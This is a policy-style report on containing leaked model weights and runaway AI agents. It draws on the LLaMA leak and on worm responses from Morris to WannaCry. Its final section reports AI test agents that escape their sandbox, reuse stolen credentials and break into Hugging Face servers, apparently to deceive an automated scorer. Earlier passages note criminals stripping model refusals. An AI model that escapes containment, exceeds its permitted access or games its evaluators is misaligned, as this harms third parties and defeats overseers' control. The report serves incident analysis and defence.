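| 19 March | Several universities release Vicuna, trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online | $300 |
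| 3 April | The University of California, Berkeley releases Koala, another chatbot | $100 |

By one rough measure, the improvement was large. The Vicuna team had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, grade the answers of several chatbots, with ChatGPT's score set at 100 per cent. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the results for the versions with 13 billion parameters. LLaMA scored 68 per cent, Alpaca 76 per cent two weeks later, and Vicuna 92 per cent a week after that. The Google researcher considered the grading method suspect but agreed that Vicuna was materially better than its predecessors. University groups could have applied to Meta for the weights, so some of this work would have happened without a leak, but the memo attributes much of the activity to the leaked copies.

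Cheap retraining also made the licence harder to enforce. Many of these projects used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a small separate file. People could share that file without sharing Meta's weights, and anyone who already had LLaMA could apply it. A developer trying to recall a leaked model therefore soon has to find many altered versions as well as the original.

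There is much less evidence of harm. The senators feared fraud, malware and harassment, and they noted that LLaMA would write a letter from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. But the main use they cited was people automating their conversations on the dating app Tinder. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, and allowed many commercial uses. The episode is good evidence of how quickly weights spread and strangers improve them, but LLaMA was not capable of serious damage, so its leak is poor evidence of what would follow the leak of a model that was.

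### Stolen access since 2025

There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft or leak of a frontier developer's weights in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that none occurred, since a thief would have good reason to keep quiet and the victim might not know.

The reported thefts are of things other than weights. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, from one model to another. A rival could use such traces to train its own model more cheaply, but would not get OpenAI's weights.

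Criminals also hijack models that other people are running. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and recorded more than 127,000 outside requests. One visitor sent a full set of instructions for an AI agent, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026). The agent was to look for vulnerable computers, steal passwords and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

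When someone uses a model without permission, which news reports call a stolen model, the owner can end the theft by closing the connection or cancelling the password, and money can cover the bill for computing time. Once the thief has the weights, the owner can no longer end the theft, and money cannot make good the loss.

### Copying takes minutes and nobody can prove deletion

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest openly published models at about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A fast commercial internet line carries 10 billion bits a second, so it can copy the file in 800 seconds, or just over 13 minutes. If everyone who has the file sends it to one new person every 800 seconds, the number of copies doubles each round and reaches 1,024 after ten rounds, or about two and a quarter hours. Most home connections are much slower, but 17 days passed between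 the LLaMA torrent and Meta's notice to GitHub, long enough for a single 10-gigabit line to send a one-terabyte file more than 1,800 times.

A developer can slow the first copy by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. At 10 million bits a second, the same file would take more than nine days to transfer, which gives the security staff a chance to notice. Once the file is outside, the developer cannot control how fast it is copied.

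A leak to a few known people is easier to deal with than a public one. The police can seize their computers, a court can order them not to share the file, and a government can pressure a company or state that has it. Barnett agrees that the authorities might be able to stop further spread in such a case, but have little chance once thousands of strangers have downloaded the file. But he thinks it would be extremely difficult to confirm that none of the known holders had made another copy.

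Deletion is hard to verify because copying leaves the original unchanged. A holder can let an inspector watch him erase a disk, but that doesn't show whether he has a second disk in another building. Even an honest developer could not easily prove that it had deleted its own model, because training a large model involves many copies spread over many chips, and developers save further versions along the way. Barnett considers tracking them all with tamper-proof logs. He objects that someone could still extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which reconstructs data from physical signs such as a chip's power use, and that the developer would be in the best position to do it. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

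### Running a leaked model out of sight

If nobody can find all the copies, another option is to stop people from running them. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses this option while considering whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided to. He examines a plan to move all large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and leave small groups alone.

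That plan targets training. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to train, but only a few to run. Barnett therefore thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster too small to be monitored. He means a model that could cause catastrophic harm, help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. If its weights got out, stopping people from using it might become effectively impossible, and he classes such a release as almost impossible to reverse. Governments would have to find and monitor even small clusters, so he would rather they prevented such a model from being trained.

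This argument is based on the size of current models, not on an actual incident. It also leaves out that a thief with a few GPUs could answer only a few requests at a time, too few to serve millions of people or run a very large number of agents. Cutting off compute could still limit large-scale use of a leaked model, but it would do little to stop someone from using the model to plan one crime.

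Criminals already run AI models on unmonitored machines when they can. The security firm Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and saw a sharp rise in mentions of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) explains that these models appeal to criminals because no AI provider checks requests, keeps records or closes accounts when the model runs on a rented server. Some forum members also remove a model's trained refusals themselves.

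### What money can still do

A leaked model fails the first of the four conditions for lending, because the harm spreads through copies of the weights rather than through a shortage of cash. The developer might run short of cash if customers left after a theft, and a loan could then save the company, but it would not recall the copies.

A rich developer could meet the second condition, that the borrower's assets cover the loan, but this would not affect the leak. The third condition fails completely after a public posting because there is no borrower to name. A single thief who demands a ransom looks more like a counterparty, but he can take the money, hand over a disk and keep a copy. Nobody can check whether he has done so, whereas a central bank can tell whether a bank has repaid it. Paying him also shows other thieves that weights are worth stealing.

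The remaining condition is speed. Copying the weights takes minutes, but after a leak people need protection against whatever the model can do, and that takes much longer to produce. Money is useful if someone spends it early enough. Suppose a leaked model is good at finding flaws in software. If a well-meaning user of the same model finds a flaw before an attacker does, the software's maker can write a patch to fix it, and everyone who installs the patch is safe from that flaw no matter who has the weights.

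Project Glasswing is an attempt to do this on purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, so they could prepare their defences. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that OpenAI soon made a similar offer with its own model before releasing it more widely, and that Google followed in July.

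The number of flaws such a programme finds is a poor measure of its success, because someone still has to write and test each patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Volunteers maintain much widely used software, and a small hospital may have nobody free to update its machines. A public fund could pay for both kinds of work, which is the closest equivalent to a lender's role in a leak. It would have to make grants rather than loans, because patching produces no income to repay them.

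Patches only help against attacks on software. If a model helped someone make a dangerous virus, the equivalent of a patch would be vaccines and tests.

### Would open-weight models catch up anyway?

Sceptics can reply that guarding weights achieves little, because somebody will soon publish a model that is just as good. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. At that rate, anyone can download the equal of a model finished in January by May. A theft in January gives criminals the capability four months early, and a theft in April gives it to them one month early. Containment therefore delays criminals by four months at most, and the delay is useful only if defenders use it to prepare. Four months is enough to patch a lot of software, but the first Covid-19 vaccine took more than twice as long.

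Epoch's average can hide large differences between skills. The security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg found that open-weight models took 5 to 13 months to reach comparable results on cyber tasks, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. Even the low end of that range is longer than Epoch's average. A thief could gain a longer lead than either figure suggests by taking a model that its developer had finished but not yet released.

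The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. If companies or their governments decided that models above some level of capability were too dangerous to publish, a leak might be the only way for criminals to get one, and no published model would catch up with it. The sceptics' argument is strongest for ordinary models in a period when several companies publish freely, which was roughly LLaMA's situation in 2023.

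People can also have a capable model without doing harm with it. The same Russian study examined the leaked code of one "hacker AI" service and found an ordinary open-weight model that summarised public articles. About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid. The study also collected 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks, and a model acted with little or no human direction in only five of them. Some of those five were security tests or legal searches for flaws.

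A fund for patching has to plan for the shortest plausible lag, because attackers need only one good open-weight model. A developer setting its budget for protecting its weights should plan for the longest, since a thief could have the capability to himself for that long.

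## Slammer, Conficker and WannaCry: how self-spreading computer worms were contained

A computer worm breaks into other machines and copies itself without anyone's help, unlike a leaked file, which spreads only when people pass it on. This makes worms the nearest precedent for an AI agent that spreads by itself. Lending cannot end a worm outbreak because the problem is a spreading program, not a shortage of cash. Defenders have instead blocked the worm's traffic, repaired the flaw it used, taken over internet addresses it depended on and, rarely, deleted malicious code from other people's computers.

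### The Morris worm and the first emergency team

On 2 November 1988 a program by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began copying itself across the Internet, then a research network of some 60,000 computers. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, describes how the worm exploited flaws in two widely used programs, guessed weak passwords, and moved between computers whose users had set them to trust one another. By the next morning it was on thousands of machines. The usual figure of 6,000 is unreliable because it applies to the whole network an estimate that a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected. A Harvard researcher who asked users estimated between 1,000 and 3,000. The worm destroyed no files, but its copies used so much computing time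 that they disrupted most of the country's major research centres.

University programmers worked out repairs within about a day. A group at the University of California, Berkeley had posted patches for both flaws by late on 3 November, and by the following evening most sites had removed the worm. Getting the news to people was harder, because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the patches. According to an account in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. No organisation was responsible for the Internet as a whole, and GAO found that users did not know whom to tell about the worm and that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice about the repairs.

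Two computer scientists at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, had ended up leading the response. Six days later they proposed a permanent team, and the Computer Emergency Response Team, later the CERT Coordination Center, started on 14 November at Carnegie Mellon University. Scherlis told Communications of the ACM that the aim was to give institutions a place to safely share information they might not want to publish. The founders expected many such teams to follow, because they thought nobody would trust a single team enough. The response had lacked a trusted point of contact, which emergency funding could not have supplied that night.

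The new team could pass on a repair, but software makers had to produce it and computer owners had to install it. More than a month after the worm, several makers had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two flaws. Officials of one large maker told GAO that a single repair required about a dozen patches for different computers, and that they had to check each patch for new faults. Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw and exploit it before owners install the patch.

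### How fast a worm spreads

How quickly defenders have to act depends on how quickly the worm grows. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a simulation study from 2003, take the equation for this from the study of infectious disease. Let *i* be the infected share of all vulnerable machines, and let β be the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches in a unit of time. Then

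*di*/*dt* = β*i*(1 − *i*)

Here β*i* represents the attempts made by all infected machines, and 1 − *i* is the share of those attempts that reach an uninfected machine. At the start *i* is close to zero, so the equation is nearly *di*/*dt* = β*i*, and the infected share grows in proportion to *e* raised to the power β*t*. It has doubled when β*t* equals ln 2 (about 0.69), so the doubling time is about 0.69/β. Growth slows later, when most attempts reach machines that are already infected.

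For a worm that picks its targets at random, β is *rN*/2³², where *r* is the number of addresses an infected machine probes each second, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³², about 4.3 billion, is the number of addresses in the standard internet numbering system of the time. The simulations use figures modelled on Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours on 19 July 2001. At ten probes a second, β is 10 × 360,000/2³², or 0.00084 per second. Each infected machine infects about three others an hour, and the number of infected machines doubles every 14 minutes. The simulated worm therefore spreads faster than the real Code Red, which doubled about every 37 minutes.

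Now suppose that defenders disconnect and repair infected machines at a rate γ, so that a machine stays infectious for a time 1/γ on average. If *s* is the share of machines that are still vulnerable and do not yet have the worm, the equation becomes

*di*/*dt* = β*si* − γ*i*

The outbreak shrinks whenever β*s* is smaller than γ. At the start *s* is almost 1, so defenders have to remove the average infected machine before it infects another. If β is three an hour, they have 20 minutes. If they take an hour, the outbreak keeps growing until fewer than a third of the machines are still vulnerable. Patching before the worm arrives lowers *s*, so defenders who have already patched two-thirds of the machines have three times as long to remove each infected one, on average.

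### Why nobody could have stopped Slammer in time

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software, for which a patch had been available since 2002. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. Within about three minutes the infected machines were sending more than 55 million probes a second, and within ten the worm had infected over 90 per cent of vulnerable machines. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses, which they regard as a minimum.

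Slammer spread fast because it fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which an infected computer could send without waiting for a reply, whereas Code Red had to wait for each target to answer. An infected machine sent about 4,000 probes a second on average. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured 8.5 seconds. At the measured rate, each infected machine infected another roughly every 12 seconds.

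If the outbreak began with one machine, the equation gives about 130 infections after one minute and 14,000 after two. To hold the worm to 1 per cent of 75,000 machines, every network in the world would have had to block it within about 80 seconds of the first infection. To shrink the outbreak by cleaning machines, defenders would have had 12 seconds for each. Even an engineer already watching his screen would have needed longer than that to rule out a fault in his own equipment.

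Many sites blocked the worm within an hour, even though it struck on a weekend. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) conclude in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that this did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Blocking the worm did relieve the congestion that caused most of Slammer's damage. The worm carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything, but its traffic knocked out part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

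The defenders were also lucky in how the worm travelled. Slammer's packets were easy to recognise and used port 1434, a numbered channel that few critical services needed, so operators could block it with little disruption. Blocking the port that carries ordinary web pages might have done more harm than the worm. A stealthier worm could also have stopped sending after ten minutes, before anyone had identified it, and stayed hidden on 75,000 machines for later use.

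### How fast and how complete a quarantine has to be

If people are too slow to block a worm, machines would have to do it. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated two defences. With address blocking, every network drops all traffic from machines on a shared list of infected addresses. With content filtering, networks recognise the worm's code and drop any traffic containing it. The researchers counted a defence as fully effective if it held infections to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours in at least 95 out of 100 runs.

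In a simulation of Code Red where every machine on the Internet took part in the defense, address blocking worked if the system reacted within 20 minutes of each infection. The removal equation gives the same limit, because a blocked machine can no longer infect others. Content filtering worked if it started within two hours. It allowed more time because one description of the worm's code can stop every copy at once, unless the worm rewrites its code as it spreads. Address blocking needs a new entry for every infection, so it never catches up if entries are added too slowly.

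Faster worms leave much less time to respond. To keep infections to 10 per cent when a worm sends 100 probes a second, a defence must react within 3 minutes if it blocks addresses and within 18 minutes if it filters content. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering must start within 2 minutes. Slammer sent probes faster than that but had fewer vulnerable machines to find, so it was equivalent to a worm sending about 830 probes a second on this scale. A perfect worldwide filter would have had to recognise Slammer and start blocking it in little more than two minutes.

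No real filter covers the whole world, so the researchers repeated the exercise on a map of the 11,582 networks that made up the Internet on the day Code Red spread, with a reaction time of two hours. When three-quarters of these networks filtered traffic at their customers' borders, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines, but when only the 40 largest internet service providers filtered, it reached less than 5 per cent, because those providers also carry other networks' traffic.

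The result is encouraging for emergency planners because forty firms are few enough to call together, but it does not hold for faster worms. The 100 largest providers covered 99.7 per cent of the routes between networks. However quickly they started filtering, a worm sending 100 probes a second could still reach at least 18 per cent of machines through the other 0.3 per cent. The exact figures apply to the Internet of 2001, but the problem is general because a fast worm needs only a few unfiltered routes to spread.

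### Conficker and the race for domain names

Conficker spread more slowly than Slammer and lasted much longer. It appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw it exploited, and it infected millions of computers. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes it as a tool for building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely.

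Conficker was designed to receive instructions through domain names, the addresses that people type to reach a website. Each day every infected computer generated the same list of 250 meaningless names and tried to contact them. The author could generate the list too, register one of the names and put instructions there. The computers accepted only code signed with a secret key, which presumably only the author had, so outsiders could not use the channel to switch the worm off. But researchers worked out how the worm made its list, so they could register the names first. The infected computers then contacted the researchers' machines, which sent no instructions and recorded where the connections came from.

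For a while, the cost of registering domain names limited this defence. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye had used the same method against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. It worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford it and the criminals regained control. By January 2009 a small company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 Conficker names a day at its own expense. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) gives a chronology of what followed. Piscitello worked for the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the domain name system. Several firms, including Microsoft, contributed to the fees, but those involved still thought the arrangement could not last.

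Avoiding the registration fees was a better solution. A registry, the organisation that keeps the list of names under one ending such as .com, can refuse to let anyone register a given name. On 3 February 2009 the registries for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz volunteered to block Conficker's names. A modest emergency fund could have kept FireEye going against Srizbi, but Conficker's defenders no longer needed such a fund for those five endings once the registries blocked the names.

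Within weeks the worm's author released a new version. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under about 110 domain endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. ICANN and the volunteers, by then known as the Conficker Working Group, had less than three weeks to respond. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), ICANN staff began contacting the registry for every affected ending, while the working group assembled information packs for internet service providers.

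Each infected computer would try only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single name that slipped through would reach about 1 per cent of the computers in a day. But if the registries blocked 99 per cent of the list and the worm's author registered the remaining 500 names, more than 99 per cent of the computers would find at least one. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) reports that the worm's operators had already registered some names before the group could when the list was short, and nearly a million machines received the new version despite the blocking.

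The new version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another, without using a domain name. Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy to waste their time. In April the botnet installed a program that sent spam and frightened people into buying fake security software, apparently because the author had given a criminal group access to the botnet.

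### Who could block a name, and who could clean a computer

Nobody in the working group could give orders to every registry. ICANN had contracts with the registries for general endings such as .com and could waive terms that hindered the response. SecurityWeek points out that the registries for countries' endings generally had no formal relationship with ICANN and had to follow local law. Some would not block anything without a court order. Piscitello notes that even a one-day delay could weaken the response, because the list changed daily. In other cases the contact details were wrong, or the person who answered had no authority to act. ICANN later created a procedure for registries for general endings to request a contractual waiver during an emergency.

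Blocking domain names also did not remove the worm from infected computers. The group offered removal tools but could not make anyone use them. About seven million computers still had some version of Conficker in October 2009, a year after the patch, so γ in the model was close to zero. The Rendon Group gives several reasons. One security firm estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, and people with counterfeit copies of Windows were much less likely to install it. The worm turned off automatic updates and blocked the websites of security companies. It also copied itself to USB sticks, which could reinfect a company's network after it had been cleaned. Many owners never noticed the worm because it used little of their computer's power.

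The group's members think their biggest success was keeping the worm's author from using the botnet, and their biggest failure was not getting the infected computers cleaned. The evidence for the failure is stronger than the evidence for the success. The author never did anything as destructive as people feared, but the publicity may have put him off, or he may never have planned to do more.

### WannaCry and a lucky registration

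WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March, using code from a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and unknown hackers had published in April. Within days the worm had hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Hospitals in England had to cancel appointments and send ambulances elsewhere.

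On the first afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, saw that the worm tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody owned. He routinely registered such domains, and he bought this one for about ten dollars, expecting it to help him count infections, much as the Conficker researchers had done. But each copy of WannaCry checked that address before encrypting files or spreading further, and shut down if it got an answer. After the registration, new copies did no damage on any computer that could reach the address.

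Hutchins did not know that registering the domain name would stop WannaCry when he paid for it. The worm's creators probably meant the check to detect the test systems in which researchers study malicious programs, since many of these answer every request, even for unregistered names. They could have left the check out, and altered versions without it appeared within days. Conficker's author had avoided this mistake eight years earlier by making infected computers ignore anything without the right digital signature.

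The switch did not recover files that the worm had already encrypted, and it did not protect networks whose security settings kept the worm from reaching the address. Someone also had to keep the address online, because any copy that got no answer would keep running. Emergency planners can have someone look for such a switch in the first hours, but they cannot count on finding one.

### Deleting malicious code under a warrant

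WannaCry's switch worked because its authors had built it into the worm. When malware has no such switch and owners do not clean their computers, the authorities can try to do so themselves. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) did this on hundreds of privately owned servers in April 2021.

Earlier that year hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, which organisations use to run their own email. They left behind web shells, small scripts that let them return later and give the server commands. Microsoft published patches for the flaws on 2 March, but these did not remove web shells already installed. Many owners deleted the scripts, but others did not. With the approval of a federal court in Texas, FBI agents connected to the remaining web shells they knew of, copied each one as evidence, and sent a command that made the server delete it. The Department of Justice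 announced the operation on 13 April. The web shells did not spread by themselves, but a government could use the same procedure on machines infected with a worm.

The legal basis was Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which normally lets a judge authorise searches only within the judge's own district. Since December 2016 the rule has also allowed a single warrant to cover hacked computers in five or more districts, letting agents search them remotely and seize or copy electronic information. The warrant in this case treated deleting the web shells as part of a seizure.

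The warrant gave the FBI narrow powers and covered only computers in the United States. The FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malicious software, so hackers could have broken in again through the same flaw if the owner did nothing. It told owners afterwards, mostly by email, so a mistaken command could have damaged a server while its owner was unaware of the operation. The method also depended on the hackers' choice of tool. A web shell runs commands from anyone who knows its location and password, whereas Conficker would have rejected an unsigned command from the FBI.

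### Ranking the four methods

The table lists the methods from fastest to slowest, judged by how long each took to have a wide effect.

| Method | Speed in these cases | Authority needed | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering traffic | Within an hour for Slammer, which was too late to limit the spread; automatic filters could act in minutes | Each operator's control of its own network | Can block legitimate traffic |
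| Seizing control points | Hours for WannaCry, weeks for Conficker | An unowned name needs only a buyer; mass blocking needs registries and sometimes courts | Can interfere with legitimate sites whose names match the list |
| Patching | About a day to write in 1988; 16 days to reach most machines with the Code Red flaw | The software maker's work and each owner's consent | Can introduce new faults and shows attackers the old one |
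| Remote removal | About six weeks after the Exchange patches | A court warrant | The state alters private machines, possibly without the owner's knowledge |

Patching needs the least authority, because owners need nobody's permission to repair their own machines. Filtering needs more, seizing control points more still, and remote removal the most. Seizing control points usually has the mildest side effects, since few people have a use for a domain name made of random letters. Patching is nearly as safe when the maker has tested the patch, though a faulty update can stop computers from working. Filtering can have almost no side effects, as with port 1434, or it can do more harm than the worm. Remote removal also ranks last on side effects, because the owner has not agreed to the risk.

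Filtering and seizure give defenders time to patch, but neither repairs any machines. A public fund for patching, like the one suggested for leaked weights, would help most before an outbreak. Remote removal makes sense for machines whose owners still haven't acted. To use it in less than six weeks, a government would need to have a tested command and a draft warrant application ready before the outbreak.

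## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026, tested against worm defences

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the site that had removed copies of LLaMA at Meta's request. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked how this differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". Two differences matter for stopping such agents. These agents looked for another way in when one failed, whereas a worm repeats a fixed method. The model behind them also ran only on OpenAI's computers, unlike a worm, which runs on every machine it infects.

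### How a test became a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI model must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI switched off some of their safeguards. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it off the internet and apart from the other agents. The agents could install software only from an internal store. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the agents used this store to leave each other messages and then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

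Agents were leaving notes in the store by mid-May, two months before the break-in, and on 26 May some agents reached the internet through it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store, and the next day responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the store, closed the flaw and let the tests resume on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again by a different route.

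On 10 July an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users on a public page and posted them for the other agents. Early on 11 July, a Saturday, an agent got a Hugging Face server to return confidential data, and that afternoon another ran its own commands there. In less than 13 hours the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

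| Date in July 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, without knowing which model drove it |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
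| 20 | OpenAI links the intrusion to its own agents and blocks ExploitGym from running |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23 | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work with the main model's family, and locks away the weights |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 | OpenAI finds one more version still running and shuts it down |

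The harm to Hugging Face's customers was small. According to the company, as quoted by Schneier, the agents opened no customer content except five datasets that seemed to relate to the tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. An attacker who wanted to plant malicious code in those files might have done far more damage with the same access.

### What the agents were looking for

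OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examine the agents' records for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

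Many of the agents had tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among the test's 898, and they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the board. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had a way to produce the correct answer to any task without carrying out the attack it called for.

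The agents did not rely on it because, according to their written reasoning, they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject an answer obtained that way. So hundreds of agents worked on deceiving the scorer, and some went to Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. METR concludes that this, more than stealing answers, was the main purpose of the attack. OpenAI's report describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online, but METR's explanation fits the sequence better because the agents already had the answers before the break-in. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

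These findings rely heavily on one of the two models under investigation, a weakness that METR describes at length. The records were too long for people to read in six days, so the investigators had that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. It made errors that they took some time to catch, and they expect that others remain. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of motives, which depends more on which passages the model selected.

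The agents' motive affects how much credit the defenders deserve, because activity was already falling when Hugging Face cut the agents off, and agents working for a criminal might have kept going. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 recovered actions on 11 July, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. METR attributes the drop partly to the lack of anything useful about the scorer, and partly to many runs ending together around the start of 12 July, for reasons it could not establish.

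### Detection, attribution and shutdown

The agents first took confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The last recovered action in the company's reconstruction, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, so the agents had about 58 hours. They downloaded the private code repositories shortly before 01:00 on 13 July, and Hugging Face would have prevented this if it had shut them out within a day and a half.

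The intrusion happened over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with spotting the attack, and lists among the company's fixes a change that gets serious alerts to staff within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that some of the 58 hours passed between the automated detection and a person acting on it.

Hugging Face did not need to know who was attacking in order to respond. It closed the flaws, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. These steps work equally well against a criminal, a foreign state or a runaway AI test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement by the time OpenAI came forward.

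Attribution took another week and happened almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have some stolen credentials cancelled, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Both companies had been investigating the same agents. By then the delay could no longer hurt Hugging Face, but OpenAI was still exposed. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model had found a signing key that the earlier agents left behind, and used it to regain administrator control of the software store.

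OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, and the shutdown was quick once somebody decided on it. In those hours, agents took control of one of the machines the software store ran on and read 956 passwords and keys from OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not remove the model from use entirely until 25 July, or 29 July counting a version it had overlooked.

The most damaging delay came before any of these. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several signs that its models were breaking out. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI had an alert and let the run continue, when it could have suspended the cyber tests until somebody understood the alert. OpenAI says that its new monitoring software, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security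 staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI is judging its own system with hindsight, and an earlier alert helps only if people act on it. OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false addresses this problem more directly than the software does.

The case was unusual in this respect. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models sort 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. Where the system was an agent and a stop would have been possible, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical means. OpenAI had the means and the authority to end its own test at any time, but in June nobody there thought the alert serious enough to do so.

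### The four worm defences

Defenders fought worms by filtering traffic, seizing control points, patching, and removing malicious code from other people's machines. How well each method would work against an AI agent depends on where the agent's model runs. In July 2026, the model ran on OpenAI's servers. An agent that could copy its own weights to other computers would be harder to stop.

| Defence | Agents running from the developer's servers | Agents that copy their own weights |
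|---|---|---|
| Filtering traffic | Strong at the developer's network, weak at the victim's | Weak everywhere |
| Seizing control points | Strong, because the developer can end the runs | Weak, unless the copies share an account or a server |
| Patching | Closes known flaws, but agents can find others | The same |
| Remote removal | Simple on the developer's machines | Misses any copy that nobody has found |

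Filters stopped Slammer's packets because they were all alike, but the July agents' actions were less uniform. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the agents changed routes and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, thought the agent was mapping out what it could do. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions, and an agent that can try so many things in a few days can succeed even if many of them fail.

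Filters that look for behaviour could still catch an agent that rewrites its code. Elastic, which sells security software, describes how the agents widened their access from a first foothold, collected credentials and moved from one server to the next. An intruder has to do such things whatever code it uses, and OpenAI notes that the agents' behaviour resembled coordinated attacks by more traditional intruders. But these filters raise more false alarms than a filter for one known packet, so somebody has to check the results, which brings back the delay.

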